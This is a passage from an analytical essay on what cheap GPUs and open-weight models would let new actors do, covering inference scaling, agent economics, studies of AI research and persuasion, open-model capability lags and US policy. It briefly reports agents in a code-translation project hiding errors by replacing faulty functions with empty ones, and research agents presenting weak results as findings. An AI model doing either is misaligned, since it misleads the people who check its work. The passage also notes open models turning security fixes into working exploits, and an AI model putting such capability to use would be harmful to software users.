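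Offloading loses most of the benefit of batching. With 64 users, the GPUs would copy about 680 gigabytes for each step, which takes 1.7 seconds. The users would share about 37 tokens per second, which is barely twice what one user gets alone and too little to run a customer-service business.

Copying slows the reading of long documents much less, because each copied expert can process thousands of tokens at once. The eight H100s, running at 40% of their peak, would need about 6.5 seconds for a 100,000-token document, not counting attention's comparisons. If the software split the document into four pieces, copying the experts would take about 10 seconds in total, and much of that could happen during the arithmetic. In a ten-hour night, the server could read roughly 360 million tokens but write only about 1.3 million. It could sort a large archive or answer one short question about each document,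 but it couldn't write a long report on each one.

Computers not built for data centres also compete for single-user work. According to Mint, Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they have enough memory to hold the model at 8 bits per parameter. A newcomer who wants one private assistant can plug both machines into an office socket, while a used H100 server needs ten kilowatts of power and cooling.

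## What running models at large scale adds

Three H100 servers are enough to run a strong open model. A newcomer with a thousand GPUs could use the extra capacity to run more computation on one hard problem. Researchers call this inference scaling, and it can solve problems that a single quick attempt would not. The newcomer could instead run many copies of the model on separate problems, which mainly gets more work done.

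### More attempts at one problem

The simplest form of inference scaling is longer reasoning. Writing out steps before answering takes another 2N FLOP per extra token and lets the model check a result or try a different approach. Each token depends on the ones before it, so extra servers do little to speed this up. Three H100 servers could generate at most 90 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K3, so a million tokens of reasoning would take about three hours.

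In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times from the beginning. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ. As in reinforcement learning, scattered servers can share this work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
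|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated sampling can therefore make up for a weaker model, up to a point. Fourteen attempts with a 5% chance of success each are about as good as one attempt with a 50% chance. If the weaker model's chance is only 0.05%, it needs almost 1,400 attempts to match that, and if its chance is zero, more attempts won't help.

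Search methods check partial solutions and continue only from the promising ones. Suppose a solution takes four steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds one time in 10,000. If software can confirm each step before the model starts the next, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 40 in total. But for many problems, there is no reliable way to judge a half-finished solution.

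### Finding the right answer

A correct answer among a hundred attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. When correct answers are rare, even a fairly accurate checker may not be enough. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones.

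*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how useful repeated sampling is and how much it depends on a checker. With one attempt at each of a set of real software faults, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9%. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed with a single attempt. The programs' own tests checked whether each fix worked.

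By the same formula, 250 attempts would have fixed practically every fault if the model had had a 15.9% chance on each. But 44% remained unfixed, so its chance must have been much higher than 15.9% on some faults and close to zero on many others.

The same paper tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems without a checker. Going from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But software also had to choose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or by asking another model to rate the answers. Even with the method that improved most, the extra attempts raised the share of correct choices only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

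Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one with an expensive model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. These models are now outdated, but the comparison is still relevant to newcomers with cheap chips and an open model.

Later work on stronger models found a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would not solve many more of the problems in another hundred attempts. Newer models have since raised the limit by solving harder problems.

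### What larger budgets bought in 2026

Mathematics allows an unusually strict test of inference scaling because software can verify formal proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. Epoch AI gave five closed models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

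Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. This comparison slightly understates the benchmark run's results, because that run also solved a third problem for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that solution in *FrontierMath Erdős* because their software had charged Astra at too low a price.

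Most of the extra money went on problems that Astra never solved. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, at $47 to $271 per solution. On the remaining problems, it succeeded in only 4 of about 190 attempts. Repeated attempts mattered most for the few problems that Astra solved only some of the time, such as two that it solved once in three tries.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by proofs from a set of more than 700 that OpenAI released. The list doesn't give the cost of those proofs, so they are little help in judging the value of extra computation. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies often don't disclose how many attempts failed.

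Problems outside mathematics are often harder to check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improve on several kinds of tasks when they can use far more tokens than usual and submit an answer up to 999 times. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. The table shows average gains for six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

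| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

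The usual token budgets on the two computing tests are already large, so the small gains there don't mean that extra tokens are useless for such work. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large brought almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the software told models whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller gain overstates the benefit to a user with a new question, who would have to pick the right answer from those submitted, because the score counts a problem as solved if any of them was correct.

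McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally scored higher with large budgets than older ones did. The newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. How much a newcomer gains from extra computing therefore depends a good deal on the model it can get.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. For tasks in software engineering and computer security, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens any tested model needed. Tasks that would take a person a minute took thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks took millions, while a week of work could take billions. The relationship varies widely between tasks and may change as models become more efficient.

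### How many agents 1,000 GPUs could run

Many copies of a model would usually work as agents. An agent works in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. The number of agents a cluster can run depends on how much text each one reads and writes.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large software project that ran for 11 days with up to 64 agents working at a time. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion, not counting text already in the model's cache. If all 64 worked the whole time, each wrote about 11 tokens per second and read about 97 on average.

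Suppose 1,000 H100s run Kimi K3 in groups of eight servers, and each agent keeps 100,000 tokens in the cache. With their memory full and no losses, the chips could write about 240,000 tokens per second in total. If they only read, they could process about 1.9 million tokens per second at 40% utilization. The number of agents they could support is

n = 1 / (w/W + r/R)

where w and r are the tokens that one agent writes and reads per second, and W and R are the totals that the chips could write or read if they did nothing else. This gives 1 / (11/240,000 + 97/1,900,000), or about 10,000 agents.

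Actual software would fall short of these speeds. 10,000 agents would not quite fill the chips' memory, so batches would be smaller and writing would be less efficient. About 5,000 agents, or five per GPU, is a safer estimate. At late November's rent of $2.95 per GPU-hour, each agent would cost about $0.59 per hour.

If the cluster were split into groups of three servers, each group would have to store its own copy of Kimi K3. The remaining memory would hold only about 4,200 such agents, even before any loss of speed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, needs one-thirteenth as much arithmetic per token read as Kimi K3 and far less memory for its cache, so 1,000 H100s might run around 100,000 agents.

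By this estimate, three H100 servers could have handled all 64 agents in Sumner's project. Renting them for 11 days would cost about $19,000. Sumner estimates that using the closed Claude model cost about $165,000, and the same tokens would cost about $50,000 at Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3. But nobody has shown that Kimi K3 could do the same job, or do it with the same number of tokens.

### Software and research

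Whether thousands of agents can do something that one cannot, or only more of the same, depends on the work. Sumner's project shows what they can do under favourable conditions. He wanted to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

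The work was easy to divide. One agent translated a file, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. When the new code produced about 16,000 errors on its first full check, the software split them among 64 agents. The existing tests, with more than a million checks, did not depend on the programming language, so they could confirm that the new version behaved like the old one.

Sumner accepted the new code after it passed all the tests. His team later fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. He works at Anthropic, which makes the model he used, but some outside evidence supports his account. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

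Running many agents also caused problems. At first they disrupted each other's work by changing shared files at the same time. Some removed errors by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and correcting the process, so the project still depended on a person who knew the program well.

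Research usually has no test suite with a million checks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and had six days, $3,000 for the model and a further budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

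The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When other AI models criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued as before.

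Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, so cheaper computation would not have solved the problem. Running 5,000 agents like these might produce thousands of weak papers, and someone would have to read them all to find a good one. The evidence is limited because the study covered only two papers and the graders knew AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, another closed model, showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

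The two projects support a narrow version of the claim that volume is a capability. Many agents can finish a project too big for one person if someone can divide it into parts and software can check each part, but adding agents doesn't supply judgment that the individual agents lack.

### Persuasion and computer security

Persuasion depends on volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Leading AI systems persuaded people more reliably than human experts, including world championship debaters. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

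The AI's advantage came mainly from how quickly it provided a lot of information. When the experimenters limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. In this case, volume within a single conversation was part of the skill. The experimenters did not test what happens when someone runs many such conversations at once.

By the earlier estimates for Kimi K3, a newcomer with 1,000 H100s could hold about 110,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens at the same time. But people would have to be willing to talk, as the participants in the experiments were, and they might pay less attention if many such systems contacted them. An open model might also be less persuasive than the systems in the experiments.

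Computer security is better suited to large-scale computation than most work is, because a successful result is often easy to confirm. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its security tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One long exercise would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, concluded that testing with small budgets understates what recent models can do.

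A better model can replace much of this computation. AISI also reports that two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, almost always succeeded on the longest tasks in one of its test sets, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. Older models had done much worse under the same cap. For a newcomer, the quality of the next open model may therefore matter more than a further drop in rents.

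Large-scale searches also help defenders, but people still have to deal with the results. Since Bun was translated, Sumner's team has used software to feed unusual inputs to parts of the program 100 billion times. The software sends the faults it finds to Claude, which proposes repairs for human engineers to review. The runs have led to only about 15 proposed repairs.

### More code, but few more users

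Software development already provides evidence of what happens when one stage of production becomes much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

| Measure of output | Increase with all generations of AI tools |
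|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The drop was even steeper for agents that work alongside a programmer, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

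This is probably because human work at later stages limits the result. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code is worthless without extra human work, and higher values mean one can more easily replace the other.

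A standard formula for production shows what 0.25 implies. If code x and human effort h count equally at one stage, output is

y = (0.5x⁻³ + 0.5h⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, as would unlimited code. These figures assume that code and human effort have equal weights, so they are not estimates for any particular company.

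This limit could ease if AI learned to do more of the later work. Demirer and colleagues also could not measure quality directly, and they did not cover software that companies use only internally. The lack of growth in app use may mean that many of the new apps are poor or that users need longer to find the good ones, but the researchers could not tell which.

Cheap GPUs would put a newcomer in a similar position. If 5,000 agents each finished one piece of work per hour, day and night, they would produce 120,000 pieces a day. If each piece took a person 15 minutes to check, the newcomer would need 3,750 reviewers working eight hours a day. If software could do almost all the checking, as in the Bun project, a few experts might be enough.

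## Why new actors would depend on open weights

Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference all start from a pretrained model. A newcomer with a mid-sized cluster could pretrain its own, but it would probably be worse than one it could download. The capabilities that cheap chips can spread therefore depend mostly on which weights companies release, and on whether they would keep releasing them after a bust.

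### How far open models trail

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. This test is lenient, because an open model passes if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the lag is six months. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

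Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that each can do. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours, which would put an open model at about 7.

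Mozilla's fit also gives open models a shorter doubling time, 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That looks optimistic, because Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag grew from three months in 2023–2025 to four in 2026.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models on computer security. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises. Its internal tests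 of open models from the first nine months of 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

Later results are worse for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on security for GLM-5.3 in October, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

### What a lag in months leaves out

A lag in months measures how long ago closed models were at the open model's level, so a recent jump by closed models hardly changes it. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short tasks, but two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already made some of the largest advances in security that UK AISI had seen. Similarly, on general tests, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, even though it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

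British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models at cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of their tests used 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

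Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, so outsiders can't test them or include them in the comparison.

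Other errors make the gap look too large. Testers often run open models through hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. UK AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper to run. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both always solved, so a newcomer could make more attempts with the same budget.

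The practical gap between open and closed models depends on the job. In mostly vendor-run tests that Mozilla collected, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on computer tasks and the leading OpenAI model scored 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41% of the facts hidden in a million-token text, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

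Many buyers care more about whether a model is good enough than whether it is the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the paid programming work that made Anthropic rich, whereas almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for such work. The same is true of harmful uses, since a working attack is no less useful to a criminal when a better closed model exists. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

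### Who pays for free models

Developers can't easily earn back the cost of training a model they give away. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The developer gets no share of the hosts' revenue unless the licence requires one, so whoever pays for the training needs another reason to do it.

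Chinese developers supply most of the leading open models. A November report by the Republican chairmen of two committees, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes these releases as a state strategy. It cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also says that leading developers bear heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The chairmen want tougher policy towards China, and their evidence also fits an ordinary commercial motive. A little-known company can win foreign customers by letting them try its model for free, then charge some of them later. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi.

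Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that open models spread demand for chips beyond a few large developers. Nvidia also trains open models, and announced its Nemotron 4 family in December.

Meta and Mistral have less obvious reasons to release open weights. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so cheap competing models threaten its income less than they threaten OpenAI's. Mistral sells services to businesses and governments, some of which want to run models on their own machines. These motives are plausible, but they don't commit either company to future releases. In April, Meta offered Muse Spark only as a closed model, though the company later returned to open weights.

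Public projects such as Switzerland's Apertus have the most stable motive for releasing open weights, since taxpayers fund them to produce something public, but their models are the furthest behind.

### What a bust would do to releases

A bust could cut off funding for open models. Investors who had lost heavily would be less willing to fund a company that gives away its main product. Nvidia would sell fewer new chips if customers could buy used ones, and would have less to spend on open models. Developers short of cash would be tempted to keep their best models closed and charge for access.

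Some developers of open models already withhold the weights of some models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, the first such rise by an open developer. The House Homeland Security Committee says new Chinese model licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

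On the other hand, training would become cheaper, so a university or ministry with a fixed budget could train a much larger model. Companies that can't lead the market have the most to gain from releasing weights, since few people would pay for a second-rate closed model. A bust might create more such companies. State support for Chinese developers wouldn't necessarily shrink because American investors had lost money.

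But cheap chips would also let rival hosts undercut the developer on its own model. American chips also might not reach the developers that matter most, those in China. The November rule on foreign data centres already limits their access, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A glut in the United States could therefore leave Chinese developers as short of computing as before.

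A bust would probably bring more open models of modest quality but make the supply of the best ones less certain. The best ones come from a few companies with large budgets, and if two or three of those companies stopped releasing them, that would matter more than a dozen new university models.

### US policy in late 2026

The American government supports open weights in general but distrusts the Chinese models that dominate the field. A White House official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy had been "strong support". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August the administration planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. A bill by Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), which passed a House subcommittee in September, would have the Commerce Department promote American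 open models and identify barriers to their use.

Measures against Chinese models remained mild. Officials threatened sanctions in July over the distillation of American models, and Beijing threatened reprisals. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any developer for distillation, although Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's blacklist. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were discussing whether to make companies publish which Chinese models they use. The two House chairmen wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, and to give American developers of open models more access to computing.

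The main domestic dispute is about safety tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory testing of all models, open or closed, before release (Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). He argues that developers can't easily monitor open models or keep safeguards on them. Anthropic competes with open models, while Nvidia, the most prominent opponent of early restrictions, profits from them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take over in January, so the balance in this dispute may change.

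Stricter American rules would affect newcomers unequally. A ban on Chinese models could stop an American contractor from using them, but it would hardly affect a foreign university or a criminal who had already downloaded the files. Mandatory tests could delay or prevent new American releases, affecting everyone who relies on them.

### If releases stopped

Nobody can take back weights that are already public. UK AISI lists this as both a benefit and a risk of open models. Kimi K3's files fit on one ordinary hard drive, so copies would survive even if the main download sites removed them. A newcomer could keep running the last good release for as long as it had working chips.

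It could also keep improving it. The closest evidence on how much comes from Epoch AI's scores for successive models in the same family:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Estimated total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, May 2025 version: 142.2 | 9.1 | From 3.3 to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek | R1, May 2025 version: 142.2 | V3.2, December 2025: 146.5 | 4.3 | From 4.0 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
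| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, September 2025: 141.2 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026: 148.2 | 7 | From 3.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, February 2026: 146.6 | GLM-5.1, April 2026: 149.9 | 3.3 | No estimate |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and V3.2 appears to extend the same base. DeepSeek's models gained 13 points in about eleven months, roughly as fast as the best closed models, which gained 12 in the year to April 2026. The extra training took about 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by these estimates, or 26 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. A newcomer could do that much training, though reinforcement learning would use the chips less efficiently.

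A newcomer starting from a 2026 model should expect smaller gains. V3 had had little training in long reasoning, and a developer can add that training to a model that lacks it only once. The second step took slightly longer than the first and brought less than half as many points. Current open models have already had extensive reinforcement learning, and the INTELLECT-2 paper attributes its small gains to the same cause. The other two families are weaker evidence, because Kimi K2.5 used almost twice the compute of its predecessor and the difference between the two GLM models is within the margin of error.

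DeepSeek's engineers also knew their own model and may have learned from stronger closed ones. If open-weight releases stopped, the best open teacher models would stop improving, and developers of closed models are making them harder to copy. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique they could use to extract Claude's reasoning.

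More inference would also add some capability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on security tasks, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers retried its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months for recent models, the increase equals about ten months of progress. The figure is probably too high, because the researchers retried only the failures, and it comes from one closed model on one kind of work. The gain is also one-time, and newer models benefit from larger budgets too.

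On this thin evidence, post-training and more inference might keep a fixed model near the frontier for a few months to a year, and longer in subjects where software can check the answers. There seems to be no public experiment in which outside teams improved one fixed base model for several years, so nobody knows where the gains would run out. Continued pretraining on new text, as the Apertus team did, could extend that period, but it needs a cluster rather than a few servers.

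How long the model stays useful also depends on whether its user has opponents. A model that translates documents or sorts an archive well in 2026 will do the same job equally well in 2030, except where it needs to know about recent events. An attacker using the same model in 2030 would face defenders who use newer models to find and repair the flaws it can exploit.
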